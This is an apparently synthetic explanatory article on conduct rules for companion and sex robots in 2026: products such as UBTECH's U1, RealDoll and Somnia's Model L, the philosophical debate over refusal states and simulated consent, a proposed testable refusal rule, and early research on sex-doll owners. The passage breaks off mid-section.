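# Rules of conduct for companion and sex robots

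## What companion and sex robots are and where rules can act on them

Companion robots and sex robots are machines with bodies that people buy for company, touch or sex. Many have a human shape and silicone skin, and recent ones talk using the same kind of language model as a chatbot. Their bodies make them a different problem from a chatbot on a phone, because they have weight and motors, may carry cameras into a bedroom, and may have a face copied from a real person.

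A conduct rule for a companion or sex robot is a testable requirement on what the robot does, looks like or records. "The robot stops moving within one second of the word stop" is a conduct rule, but "The robot respects its user" is not, because no inspector could establish whether a robot had broken it. Lawmakers have only started to write such rules. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services took effect on 15 July 2026, and Hu (2026), in *DroidUp CEO Warns of Ethical Risks Around Emotional Companion Robots*, called them the first national framework in the world aimed at virtual companions. Among other things, they ban content that fosters emotional dependence. It is less clear whether they cover sex robots. Fullerton (2026), in *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L*, a report for the trade site SEXTECHGUIDE, thought that they seemed not to.

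### Four kinds of product

A sex doll is a life-size human figure for sexual use, without sensors, motors or conversation. Many owners prefer the term "love doll" because they also keep dolls as companions or photo models, according to *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a review of the academic literature by Döring, Mohseni and Walter (2020). Companies still sell plain dolls. The American maker RealDoll launched a male one, Logan, on 16 November 2026 for $6,999, and Fullerton (2026), in *RealDoll's Logan*, found that it had no app connection, speech or vibration. A rule can govern what Logan looks like and who may buy it, but Logan has no behaviour to regulate.

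An AI doll is a sex doll with conversational AI, usually in its head or through a phone app, that moves little or not at all. A sex robot is a human-like machine for sexual use that senses, moves and responds. A companion robot is a robot that its maker sells mainly for company or emotional support, whether or not it has a human shape.

Sellers blur these lines in both directions. RealDoll calls its next products sex robots, but they are dolls with heads that talk, blink and turn, so they are closer to the AI doll. Makers of companion robots, by contrast, have reason to play down sex. *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* (三伏, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked about romance and waterproofing at the June 2026 launch of the U1, a lifelike humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, the company replied that it sells emotional companionship and that the robot is not a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner. The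 same article reports that the founder of Realbotix, an American maker of humanoids, answered questions about the firm's past in sex products by saying that the user decides what the robot is for. Another Realbotix executive told The Robot Report that the company's robots "are not capable of physical intimacy" and that RealDoll is a separate line of business.

If a law defines a sex robot by its advertised purpose, a company can avoid the definition by changing its advertisements. A definition based on the robot's parts, such as genital inserts or touch sensors in them, is harder to avoid, but it would miss a companion robot that its owner uses for sex.

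### What people can buy in December 2026

Advertising for sex robots has exaggerated what they can do from the start. In 2010 the company TrueCompanion presented a "sex robot" named Roxxxy, priced at about $9,000. According to 三伏, it could neither walk nor move its limbs separately, and it played recorded phrases through a loudspeaker under the wig. Döring and colleagues conclude that it was only an overhyped prototype, since no customer has ever surfaced. Sex robots that did reach buyers came out in 2018, among them Harmony, from the company behind RealDoll. Its head alone cost $8,000, and its inventor reported 20 orders in the first six months. The reviewers judged all the models on sale by 2020 to be dolls with very limited AI and interactive features.

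AI dolls are now the cheap and established part of the market. WMDoll, a manufacturer in Zhongshan in southern China, tried putting Alibaba's smart-speaker software into a doll in 2021, with poor results, and in December 2024 began connecting its dolls to language models such as ChatGPT and Llama. 余 (2026), in *中国AI情趣娃娃，成了全球抢手货*, gives a price of $1,500 to $2,000 and names the United States and Canada as main markets. Conversation costs an extra $100 to $200 a month according to 余, or $100 to activate plus further subscriptions according to 三伏. Lovense, a Singapore company, has a life-size "companion doll" called Emily, which Stuff's *How AI sex robots are evolving* describes as AI-assisted.

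Fullerton (2026) reported in late October, in *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries*, that twelve owners were testing the first units of RealDoll's new generation and that the company's president, Sue Ennis, expected a price between $21,000 and $24,000. That would be about ten times the price of a WMDoll. Some of the robots will give spoken lessons about consent.

Somnia Lab's Model L comes closest to the definition of a sex robot, and nobody outside the company owns one. The Hong Kong startup advertises a machine that moves through sexual positions taught with motion-capture recordings of human performers. Fullerton found in September that the pre-order button did not work and that most of the pictures looked like computer renderings. Shipping is due in 2027. The company has advertised more than 100 positions and its founder has spoken of 165 movements, but the entry-level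 version has four.

The U1 is the largest launch so far, though its figures should be treated with caution. UBTECH reported 13,361 orders by launch day, 30 June 2026, compared with the 1,079 full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025. The U1 Lite, a half-body model, costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,650). The full-body U1 Pro costs 169,800 yuan and neither walks nor does chores. The U1 Ultra walks and costs 880,000 yuan in its female form and 990,000 yuan in its male form. Prices abroad are higher, from $27,500 to $179,995 according to eWeek's *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders*. Staff at the launch said the company sells the robot only to adults (Chang, 2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*).

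An order, however, meant a 3,000-yuan deposit that the buyer could reclaim until mid-July. By late August UBTECH's finance chief had cut the expected deliveries for 2026 to between 1,500 and 2,000, according to *交付缩水八成，优必选给具身智能泼了一盆冷水* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The first units went to two car-dealer groups and a robot theme park in South Korea, where they greet and guide visitors. On 28 September the company insisted that deliveries had begun while its online store was telling customers they had not, as 杨 (2026) reported in *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*. In November one of the dealers, Yongda, ordered 400 U1 Pros for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service. The deal was worth over 65 million yuan, according to 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026). So far, much of the work done by the best-known home companion robot of 2026 has been in showrooms.

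Companion robots without sexual functions have existed longer than sex robots and often do not look human. Nursing homes have long used PARO, a furry robot shaped like a baby seal, with dementia patients, and ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, keeps older people company at home. Companies are now marketing human-shaped robots to the same users. UBTECH lists elder care among the U1's uses, and the Shanghai startup DroidUp offers its humanoid Moya to businesses for health-care companionship, reception work and entertainment. Hu reports that DroidUp has more than a thousand orders, but the buyers may be hotels as well as care homes.

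### The parts, from skin to subscription

The outermost part is the body, a skeleton under silicone or a similar polymer, sometimes with heating. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Launches Pre-sales for Full-size Hyper-bionic Humanoid Robot on JD.com* lists the male U1 at 183 cm and 42 kg and the female at 168 cm and 35.2 kg. Weight affects safety when the robot lies on top of someone. Somnia's founder cited the risk of a fatal accident as the reason for building light robots, and the Model L tiers weigh 22 to 55 kg.

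Motors at the joints move the body. The U1 has 88 motors, including 19 in the head that produce more than 30 small facial expressions. Somnia left out walking and dexterous hands because both add weight, noise, power draw and cost. Software controls which of the possible movements a robot makes, and Somnia plans to add positions to its cheapest model by wireless update.

The software relies on sensors to detect what is happening. Every tier of Model L is planned to have touch sensors in the breasts, hips and vagina, and two cameras in the eyes. RealDoll's new heads have no cameras yet, though the company is developing them. The U1 responds without a wake word (the phrase that activates a smart speaker), which implies that its microphones are always on.

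When the user speaks, one program turns the speech into text, a language model composes a reply, and another program turns the reply into sound while motors move the robot's lips. UBTECH (2026) gives a quick response time of half a second and a lag of 20 milliseconds between voice and lips. But 杨 and 王 (2026) wrote in *机器人伴侣”订单火爆，却被吐槽“货不对板* that reporters at the launch noticed slight delays in the answers and stiff faces.

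The language model produces the robot's words, and where it runs determines who can inspect it. Chang reports that the U1's emotional model runs on a chip inside the robot, Rockchip's RK3588, and that user data stays on the device. UBTECH also promises in its launch release deep reasoning from models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Those models cannot fit on that chip. Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, 200 billion parameters take up about 100 gigabytes of memory, and the RK3588 supports 32. Presumably a small model on the robot handles quick replies and a server handles the rest, which would fit the release's phrase "minimal cloud dependency". In that case, some of what the owner says would leave the house.

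A persona is the set of instructions and settings that gives the model a name, a character and a manner. WMDoll offers eight personas. Memory is a stored record of past conversations. The software feeds parts of this record back into the model so that the model can refer to them. RealDoll plans for the doll's head and a phone avatar to share one memory, and plans to let owners import a chatbot companion from another service.

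The phone app often runs much of what the robot does. On RealDoll's earlier system, RealDoll X, the doll's face moves in step with an app. The Apple and Google stores restrict sexual content, so the owner installs the app as a file from the company, and the stores' reviewers don't check it. An undated review, Mozilla Foundation's *Realdoll X*, lists the microphone and location among the things this app uses. The app may also connect to a company server for updates, large models and storage; Somnia intends to charge extra for keeping video from Model L's eyes in the cloud. The last part is the subscription, which at WMDoll also controls memory. If the owner stops paying, the product works only as an ordinary doll.

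### Whom a rule may protect

The user comes first, because the robot can injure them with its motors, it stores their private conversations, and they may come to depend on it. Bystanders include people in the home, such as a partner, a visiting grandchild or a care worker, and now people elsewhere, such as a customer in a car showroom who walks past a humanoid with live microphones.

A real person whose likeness a maker copies is a third party with an interest. Döring and colleagues distinguish abstract dolls from portrait dolls, which manufacturers model on a porn performer, a celebrity or an ex-partner. UBTECH plans to donate 100 customised U1 robots in 2026 that recreate chosen individuals by facial reconstruction and voice copying. The groups it wants the donations to serve include children growing up apart from their parents. According to Hu's summary, the Chinese measures forbid companies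 to offer minors "virtual relatives", and a robot with an absent mother's face and voice would come very close to that. Donating the U1 for children's use also seems inconsistent with its being a product for adults only.

The last group affected is people who never meet the robot, especially women and children. Critics fear that men who practise on a compliant female machine will come to disregard consent, and that child-like dolls make child abuse seem normal. Others expect such products to replace harmful behaviour. Döring and colleagues found no experiment or observational study up to 2019 that had used an actual sex doll or robot to test these claims. Unlike rules that protect users, which can rest on ordinary product-safety reasoning, rules that protect this group need evidence that behaviour with machines changes behaviour with people.

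### Where a rule can act

The U1 Pro, which is on sale with some orders already delivered, shows where rules can act. The requirements in the table are examples of what a lawmaker could ask for.

| Point | A possible rule | Who controls it after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape | Adult face and proportions; no copy of a real person without consent | The owner, who can change wig, clothes and make-up or alter the silicone |
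| Motor limits | A cap on force; an immediate stop on command | UBTECH, through the robot's software; the listing shows no support for owners' own programming |
| Model behaviour | No claims to be human; no romantic talk with minors | UBTECH for the model and persona; the owner for the memories that build up |
| Data flow | No audio or video leaves the robot | UBTECH for the software; the owner for the Wi-Fi connection |
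| Sales terms | Adults only | The dealer, and after that whoever resells, lends or hires out the robot |

Body shape is the easiest of these to police, because an inspector can look at the product in a factory or at a port. Software is harder because it can change after approval. With Model L's planned updates, a robot that passes a test in June could move differently by December, so an approval would have to name the software version as well as the machine. WMDoll's case also involves another company. If a doll relies on ChatGPT, OpenAI can change its behaviour without the doll maker doing anything. If it runs a fixed copy of Llama, whose weights anyone can download, the maker keeps both control and responsibility.

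Sales terms lose their effect soonest. UBTECH's partner in Beijing, a Mercedes dealer group, intends to rent out U1 robots as well as sell them, and an age check on the dealer does not cover the person who rents the robot for a weekend. 证券时报's *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付* reports that UBTECH set up an ethics committee on launch day, but a committee in Shenzhen cannot observe how a rented robot is used.

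The owner's one dependable control is cutting the Wi-Fi. This stops recordings from leaving the house, but it also stops the maker from sending a fix if the motors turn out to be dangerous.

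## Whether a robot should be able to refuse sex

Philosophers and lawyers were debating whether a sex robot should be able to refuse sex before anyone could buy a working one. A refusal state, a programmed condition in which the robot declines or stops an interaction, is easy to add. Its purpose is harder to explain, because nearly everyone in the debate assumes that the robot has no experiences or will and so cannot be wronged.

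On that assumption, the question can look like a mistake. Sparrow (2017) points out in *Robots, rape, and representation* that sex is something one being does with another, so a man alone with a robot is masturbating. Yet people usually say that sex with a child, an animal or an unconscious person is wrong because the other party cannot give valid consent, and a robot cannot give it either. Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, observed that the same principle therefore seems to forbid sex with any robot. Mulert (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replies that a sock cannot consent, but nobody thinks this makes anything done with it an assault. Inability to consent matters only in a being whose consent we need in the first place.

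A robot can be programmed to simulate consent by agreeing to or refusing sex. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, explains why this simulation might matter using a distinction from the legal theorist Westen. Consent can mean either a person's actual willingness (an attitude) or the signals that communicate it (a performance). A robot has no willingness, but it can produce the signals. People also have to rely on these signals with each other, because they can't observe another person's willingness directly. Some American states now mandate affirmative consent standards, under which sexual contact is permissible only after clear positive signals. A robot can be programmed to follow or violate such a standard.

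Suk Gersen (2019) argues in *Sex Lex Machina* that the scope for regulation depends on whether the law treats sex with a robot as masturbation, an intimate relationship or sexual contact without consent. Frank and Nyholm (2017), in *Robot sex and consent*, consider a more distant case where a legal system recognises robots as "electronic persons" whose real consent is needed. They ask whether such consent is conceivable, possible and desirable, and give reasons for and against each, because the answers depend on how consent relates to free will and consciousness. Sparrow accepts that a robot able to think and feel as people do would have a right to refuse, but doubts that it would care much about sex, in which case forcing sex on it might be no worse than robbing it. Everything that follows concerns machines without feelings.

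### What a robot that always agrees expresses

In *The roboticization of consent*, Gutiu (2016) presumes that most sex robots will be made for heterosexual men and will copy a stereotype of the ideal woman. In a passage that Danaher quotes, she calls the robot "an ever-consenting sexual partner", which has become the debate's best-known phrase. Since the user never has to obtain consent, he never has to communicate or compromise. She expects this to harm women by working against recent reforms of rape law, because it teaches men that "only no means no" and that anything short of a refusal counts as agreement. She also expects it to harm the users, who may absorb these norms or withdraw from other people altogether. Danaher notes that the two predictions conflict somewhat, since a man who has withdrawn from women has fewer chances to mistreat them.

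Gutiu would have regulators require certain designs and let injured people sue, rather than impose a ban. She suggests, for example, that someone whose marriage breaks up after their spouse starts using a sex robot could claim damages from the manufacturer.

Kathleen Richardson, a British professor of the ethics of robots, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. In Danaher's summary, she objects that designers model the robot on the relation between a client and a prostitute, in which only the client's wishes count. Designing a robot this way endorses that relation and encourages users to take the same attitude to women. Programming the robot to refuse would do little to meet this objection, because the manufacturer would script the refusal for a paying customer, and the two would keep all the power. The legal scholar Carlotta Rigotti told Bongers (2025), in *Why smart sex robots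 are far from harmless*, that the campaign first called for a ban and has since moved towards opening up the subject for discussion.

Danaher thinks that most of these objections share one structure:

1. Sex robots represent bad sexual norms, through how they look or how they behave.
2. If they represent bad norms, making or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So making or using them will have bad consequences, and somebody should probably do something.

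He largely accepts the first premise. Buyers will want a sex robot to be ready whenever they switch it on, and a machine that is always ready and looks like a woman is hard to interpret in any other way. But he argues that the symbolism can change. Designers can remove it, for instance by programming the robot to refuse at random sometimes and to give a clear positive signal when it is willing to go on. Societies can also change what a practice means. Among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband who pays his wife after sex shows her respect, while elsewhere the same payment would insult her.

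If the symbolism can change, the argument depends on the second premise, and Danaher finds plausible arguments for and against that premise but no data. The closest parallel is pornography, where researchers still disagree after thousands of studies about whether it makes men more aggressive. He proposes releasing sex robots as a social experiment under rules adapted from medical research, starting with small numbers, monitoring the effects, and being willing to stop. RealDoll's present trial with twelve owners is about the right size for a start, but it tests only whether the product works.

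### The dilemma, step by step

Danaher's proposed solution, a robot that sometimes refuses sex, raises the problem of what happens after it refuses, which is the main subject of Sparrow's article. He imagines a robot in the shape of a woman that can ask for sex, agree to it and turn it down. If the user persists after a refusal, the robot retreats, then shouts that he is raping her, and struggles. A man who carries on is acting out a rape, though he is not raping anyone.

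1. A realistic female robot represents a woman, so what a user does with it represents doing the same thing to a woman.
2. A designer must either give the robot a way to refuse or leave it out.
3. If the robot can refuse, some users will carry on regardless, and what they do will represent rape.
4. If it cannot refuse, it represents a woman who is always available for sex, and that belief is central to rape culture, the attitudes that excuse sexual violence.
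5. Both designs therefore express contempt for women, and there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot modelled on a woman.

Sparrow allows for competing goods in the last step, such as sexual pleasure for people who cannot have a human partner, but he doubts that they would change the conclusion.

The third step does not depend on the designer wanting to serve rape fantasies. Sparrow holds the engineer responsible even if refusals emerge by accident from the robot's general conversational abilities, because anyone who knows the market could predict that some buyers will experiment. This has become more pressing since 2017, because modern AI dolls get their words from a language model, which can produce a reluctant or frightened character that nobody scripted.

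The argument depends mostly on its first step. A defender can say that the user desires the robot as a robot, and that some doll owners really do desire their dolls as dolls. Sparrow replies that the meaning of an action depends on how a community understands it, so a private reading cannot change what it represents, any more than a speaker can privately redefine a word. But he suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain would not see rape in sex with a robot that says nothing about consent. By his own test, then, the charge of representing rape is weak for such a robot, and he has to rely on the charge of constant availability instead. The charge of representing rape is hard to rebut for a robot that screams, because such a reaction would have no point unless it referred to the rape of a person.

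As a compromise, some of Sparrow's colleagues suggested counting a robot's silence as refusal only if the robot can simulate consent. Sparrow rejects this partly because it would give manufacturers a reason to delete the words for consent from the robot's vocabulary. Any rule that applies only to robots able to talk about consent would create the same incentive.

He does offer one way out of the dilemma, which is to make the robot look enough like a machine that sex with it represents sex with a machine. This argument works, but manufacturers would have to give up the human likeness they sell. The U1, for example, has motors in its face to make it look more human.

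The best-known real example of a refusing robot is TrueCompanion's Roxxxy, which the company advertised with several personalities. One of them, "Frigid Farrah", would "not be too appreciative of your advance" if the user touched it in a private area. After critics objected in 2017, the company replied that nobody should support or encourage rape and called the criticism "pure conjecture". In *Scripting Consenting Fictions in Sex Technology Imaginaries*, Nguyen interprets the setting as a fiction of refusal that matters only because nobody can enforce it, so that breaking it becomes the source of pleasure. That is a fair reading of the advertisement, but no customer for Roxxxy has ever surfaced, so the example shows what the company thought would sell but not how anyone used the robot.

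### The case for leaving users alone

Defenders of sexual freedom distinguish fantasy from conduct. Many of them hold that a "magic circle" surrounds games, fiction and sexual play, and that what happens inside it should not be judged by the standards that apply outside. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, because art would become fraught if every thought it prompted counted as a commitment. But he replies that we condemn racist representations without first proving that they cause racist acts, and he sees no reason to treat sexist ones differently. He falls back on virtue ethics, which judges a person's character. On this view, a man who regularly enjoys acting out rape shows a cruel disposition even if he never touches a woman.

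Some argue that sex robots could also have good effects. On the catharsis view, a robot gives dangerous desires an outlet that hurts nobody and, combined with therapy, might help wean people off them. Danaher calls this view contentious but does not dismiss it. He adds that robots could give sexual satisfaction to people who otherwise lack it. Suk Gersen raises the possibility that robots might train people to be more respectful, but says nobody knows yet.

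In his own causal argument, Sparrow compares a robot built for rape to an advertisement. If associating Coca-Cola with pleasure sells Coca-Cola, associating rape with pleasure should promote rape. He finds this convincing but admits that it would also count against many films, video games and novels, and that it has odd implications. For example, if police forces train with humanoid robots as targets, a passer-by who shoots one for fun has "murdered" it, and by the same reasoning such shootings should cause murders.

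The freedom argument took its sharpest form in a dispute over *No Mercy*, a video game released on Steam in March 2025 whose male protagonist never accepts a refusal. After Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom banned the game, its developers pointed out that consenting couples act out rape at home and nobody calls them rapists. Mulert takes the comparison seriously because in both cases every being capable of consenting does consent.

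Mulert answers that the two activities differ in structure. In what practitioners of BDSM call consensual non-consent, partners agree beforehand on limits, on how to read a "no" during the scene, and on a safe word that ends it at once. They also look after each other afterwards. The arrangement affirms the values that the pretended act violates, and she thinks this can cancel the disrespect in the pretence. A person alone with a robot has no one to negotiate with. She concludes that some role-play between people is permissible, but that using a robot designed to simulate rape never is.

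Mulert's argument explains why the human case differs without relying on claims about effects. Its weakness is that it applies so broadly. She means it to cover simulated wrongdoing with machines in general, and a player who kills a character in an ordinary video game has no partner to negotiate with either. Anyone who thinks such games are harmless needs another reason to treat simulated rape differently. The most plausible one, which Mulert borrows from the philosopher Tillson, is that simulating rape disrespects the people who have suffered it or who live with the risk of it.

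The freedom argument also counts against forcing robots to refuse. Peeters and Haselager (2019), in *Designing Virtuous Sex Robots*, illustrate this with a robot that fetches beer. If its owner is drunk but hurting nobody else, it is not obvious that the robot should refuse to bring another. They also argue that if a robot refuses an instruction and something goes wrong as a result, the owner can reasonably deny responsibility because the decision was not his.

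### Refusal as a lesson

Peeters and Haselager still think refusal could do some good. They agree with Sparrow that practising on a robot can make people worse, and infer that practising on a better robot might make them better. Sparrow doubts that treating a robot lovingly could make anyone virtuous, and compares it to patting a robot dog. Peeters and Haselager propose a "consent module", in which the robot and the user talk about what is going to happen, and the robot sometimes declines and ends the encounter. The module is meant to train compassion, which they place midway between caring only about oneself and caring only about the other person.

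They want to try it first on patients with narcissistic personality disorder who are already in therapy, with psychiatrists and sexologists supervising. The robot would learn its responses from recordings of compassionate people reacting to inappropriate behaviour. Before refusing, it would have to determine whether the user has adequate self-control and whether complying would reduce it. It could then try to persuade the user to withdraw the request by explaining its refusal, alert a therapist or a relative, or shut itself down.

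Nobody has run this trial, and the evidence that Peeters and Haselager cite is only distantly related. In one experiment, people working with software agents that sometimes made mistakes became more flexible at solving a group task. In another, groups talked and laughed more when their robot apologised for its errors. Peeters and Haselager concede that patients with narcissistic tendencies might just become better manipulators. They also admit that their only solutions for users who ignore the robot's refusal are a shutdown routine and supervision; there would be no supervision in a private bedroom.

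### Four designs and what each leaves open

The arguments are easier to compare when the designs are drawn as diagrams, with states for what the robot is doing and arrows for what moves it from one state to the next.

A robot that always agrees has the simplest diagram.

`ready → [user starts] → active → [user stops] → ready`

If the robot cannot refuse, the user can do anything its body allows at any moment, and only he can end the encounter. He has no refusal to override, so the explicit form of staged rape that Sparrow describes cannot occur. Gutiu's objection still applies in full. Sparrow thinks it applies more strongly to a robot than to a film, because a pornographic film shows an ever-willing woman only while it plays, whereas the robot represents one for as long as it exists. Having the robot say yes aloud each time would improve little, because the user would already know the answer.

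The next design can refuse sex, but the user can override the refusal. An override is any command, setting or persistence that gets the user past a refusal.

`ready → [user starts] → refusing → [command, setting or persistence] → active`

Realbotix, the maker of the Harmony robot head, sold an Android app with a virtual Harmony that would not agree to sex until the user had talked with it. Kaufman (2020), in *Reprogramming consent*, studied an online forum of the app's users. Some were angry at having to interact at all, and others looked for workarounds and found them. Kaufman concludes that the app turned consent into a game in which a hesitant partner always gives in eventually. The posts come only from users who chose to write them, and they cannot show that anyone treated a woman differently afterwards, but they do show that these buyers approached the feature as an obstacle.

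With Danaher's random refusals, a user can overcome a refusal by asking again, unless the programmer adds a waiting time. Suppose a robot refuses three times in ten and lets the user ask again immediately. By the third request, it will have agreed about 97 times out of 100. Each refusal delays the user by a few seconds and teaches him to keep asking. The robot is in effect always available, so every objection to a robot that never refuses still applies, and it also gives the user refusals to overcome.

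In *Automating Sexual Injustice* (2026), Bhardwaj, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, argues that female sex robots misinform their users about women. Their scripts come from pornography, they simulate orgasm on penetration or on command, and they treat consent as a setting. Bhardwaj's proposed remedies include "non-negotiable refusal states", interactions that the robot will not perform whatever the user instructs, such as simulating a non-consensual scenario or overriding a simulated "no". The robot should also respond to communication, not just to commands. Auditors would check compliance by looking for any override and trying to trigger it, and having one at all would count as a direct design failure.

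`ready → [user starts] → refusing → [user carries on] → refusing`

In the diagram, no command can override the robot's refusal, but the user can still use its body while it goes on refusing. If the refusal is lifelike, this is exactly Sparrow's scenario, yet the robot would pass an audit that looked only for overrides. Bhardwaj's other constraint, against simulating non-consensual scenarios, would forbid this. To obey that constraint, the robot would have to stop performing altogether once the user carries on, which is a different design.

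`ready → [user starts] → refusing → [at once] → off → [waiting time passes] → ready`

A robot that refuses and ends the session becomes an inert doll. The user can wait, walk away or use it as a doll, but it no longer reacts to him, and asking again has no effect until a set time has passed. The robot is therefore not always available, and it does not act out a struggle when it refuses.

Some may still object that sex with a switched-off robot resembles sex with an unconscious woman. Danaher opens his chapter with a scene from the television drama *Humans* in which teenage boys at a party plan to have sex with a robot that one of them has switched off. A girl asks whether they would do it to a woman they had knocked out. Mulert counts simulated incapacity, such as an "asleep" or "drunk" mode, as a form of simulated non-consent, alongside reluctance and resistance. On the strictest view that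 Sparrow considers, sex with any unresponsive doll represents sex with a drugged woman. Few people hold that view, which would condemn every sex doll ever sold. Much depends on how the robot shuts down. A robot whose voice trails off as its body slumps looks like a woman fainting, whereas one that says flatly that the session has ended and then takes a neutral posture looks like a machine switching off. The second design partly takes the way out that Sparrow offers, without changing the robot's face.

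This design also burdens the owner most, so its triggers need to be narrow. Peeters and Haselager suggest that a robot might judge the user by tone of voice, posture or a failure to take turns in conversation. Disabled and neurodivergent people may differ from the average in all of these, and a robot that locked them out for the way they speak would be a bad product and perhaps discriminatory. Bhardwaj warns that software adapting to such users might expose a profile of their vulnerabilities. A robot that refuses based on what the user asks for avoids most of these problems.

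### What RealDoll promises and what the law requires

RealDoll's planned consent lessons are the closest thing to a refusal state in a commercial robot. According to the summary of Fullerton's article, the robots "won't have sex until you've learned about consent". The lessons would add one state before the others in the diagram.

`locked → [lesson finished] → ready`

Once the owner has finished the lesson, the robot follows the rest of its design, and if nothing else can make it refuse, it always agrees. The lesson's length and whether the owner can skip it will determine whether it is more than a longer version of the conversation in the Harmony app, which came from the same group of companies. Nguyen argues that designers should treat consent as something partners maintain throughout sex, not as a box to tick beforehand. A lesson at the start is still a box to tick, though repeating it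 would help a little.

The hardware sets a firmer limit, because only the head moves. A locked head can withhold speech and expression, but it cannot close the legs or move the body away, so an owner could use the doll despite the refusal. "Won't have sex" can therefore only mean that the software won't take part. Somnia advertises the positions that Model L will take up. If it ships as planned, the robot could in principle also detect that a user had continued after a refusal and move away from him.

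No law yet requires any of this. Rigotti, who works at Leiden University, told Bongers in September 2025 that no laws dealt directly with sex robots because nobody had thought such laws might be needed. The Chinese measures of July 2026 may not cover sex robots either. Authorities have instead used laws written for other purposes. In 2018, police in Turin closed a sex-doll brothel after two weeks, citing public health rules. Rigotti regards that as a pretext for moral disapproval and thinks hiding the real reason makes for bad regulation.

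Rigotti (2025), in *The regulation of sex robots*, takes a position between prohibition and doing nothing, and blames the deadlock on both camps for treating the machines as either liberation or degradation. She opposes a general ban as symbolic and unenforceable, but would make it impossible for a robot to act out a rape. According to Universiteit Leiden's *New publication*, her article *Desire in Code* explores how to build affirmative consent into the design through the codes of conduct that the European Union's AI Act provides for. Those codes are voluntary, so they could give a willing company a standard to advertise, but a manufacturer in Hong Kong or the United States that preferred "Frigid Farrah" could ignore them. Rigotti also criticises the Act as a product-safety law that neglects gender and the robots' effect on women, so lawmakers would have to extend it before it could compel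 anything.

In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher made a case for criminalising robots designed to replicate rape, even if their use harms no person. Such a law might discourage manufacturers from building robots that can refuse sex, because a prosecutor could argue that any robot that says no and stays switched on is designed to replicate rape. A legislature that wanted both this kind of ban and a duty to refuse would have to specify what the robot must do after refusing.

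### The rule in testable form

The evidence does not justify making robots turn down ordinary sex. Nobody has shown that a robot that always agrees makes its owner worse or that one with random refusals makes him better, and random refusals would burden every user, including people for whom the robot is the only sexual partner available. Requiring robots to refuse to act out a rape is easier to defend, because most owners would lose nothing and the objection to such scenes does not depend wholly on proof of harm. The rule would restrict people who want that fantasy and would never hurt anyone, though they could still use the doll and imagine the scene without the robot playing the victim.

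The rule below therefore leaves part of Gutiu's objection unanswered, since an owner who never asks for a forbidden scene may never hear a refusal. It applies to every AI doll and sex robot, whatever its vocabulary, so that a manufacturer gains nothing by removing the words for consent. The five seconds and twelve hours are examples, and a regulator would have to set the actual figures.

1. The manufacturer publishes a fixed list of requests that the robot refuses. The list includes any request to act out rape, to resist and then give in, or to play someone asleep, drunk or unconscious.
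2. When a user makes such a request, or when the robot's sensors register that he has carried on after a refusal, the robot announces in one neutral sentence that the session is over. Within five seconds it moves clear of him if it can, and stops all sexual movement, speech and sound.
3. While refusing, the robot displays no fear, pain, struggle or pleasure.
4. For the next twelve hours no command, setting, change of persona, payment, restart or repeated request returns the robot to sexual use.

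## Whether behaviour with a sex robot carries over to people

Carry-over is the supposed transfer of habits or attitudes formed with a robot to behaviour towards people. Gutiu's objection to the ever-consenting robot and the second premise of Danaher's argument both depend on it. In 2017 Danaher could find no data for that premise. Psychologists have since surveyed or interviewed several hundred owners of sex dolls. Nearly all of this work concerns dolls that neither move nor speak, and it relies on what owners report about themselves.

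### Three hypotheses

According to the rehearsal hypothesis, a man who has sex with a doll or robot, which never has to consent, gets used to not asking for consent. Psychologists have identified several beliefs that sexual offenders often hold, such as that women are sexual objects, that men are entitled to sex, or that a man cannot control his sex drive. *Exploring the Psychological Characteristics and Risk-related Cognitions of Individuals Who Own Sex Dolls* (Harper et al., 2022) describes how a doll that is always available might strengthen such beliefs. If it does, an owner's attitudes to women should get worse after he buys the doll, and faster the more he uses it. Research on sexist jokes offers a parallel. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) cites an experiment in which men who were already hostile to women were more willing to defend inequality between the sexes after hearing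 sexist jokes than after hearing neutral ones.

The substitution hypothesis applies the catharsis view to dolls. *Sex Doll Ownership* (Harper and Lievesley, 2020) cites research that found less sexual violence in societies with more pornography. This is weak support, because rates of sexual violence also depend on policing, victims' willingness to report and much else that varies between countries and decades. If substitution works, men's sexual aggression should fall after they buy a doll, mainly among those already inclined to it, since the others have little aggression to divert.

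Dolls and robots may also have no measurable effect. Owners might still differ from other men, but the difference would have existed before the purchase and would not grow afterwards.

Sex robots could affect different men differently. In the psychologist Michael Seto's model, sexual offending requires both a motive, such as an interest in coercive sex, and a facilitator, such as an antisocial personality or drunkenness. If a robot strengthened the motive, most owners would still not act on it because they lack the facilitator. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if a few owners did serious harm.

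### Owners compared with other men

Harper and colleagues recruited 158 male owners of adult-like dolls through online forums between January 2019 and November 2020. In February 2021 they paid 135 men without dolls £2.40 each to take part through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. To measure how inclined the men were to sexual aggression, they asked them to imagine themselves as the perpetrator in five scenarios, including harassment, assault and rape. Each man rated how aroused he would be, how much he would enjoy it and whether he would do the same, on scales from one to seven.

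Owners and non-owners did not differ on this measure, or in how arousing they found the idea of coercive sex. But owners scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale for three of the beliefs linked to offending: seeing women as sexual objects, feeling entitled to sex, and regarding women as unknowable. The result on entitlement is the least secure, because answers to the seven questions meant to measure it were not very consistent with one another. Their reliability was about 0.5, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

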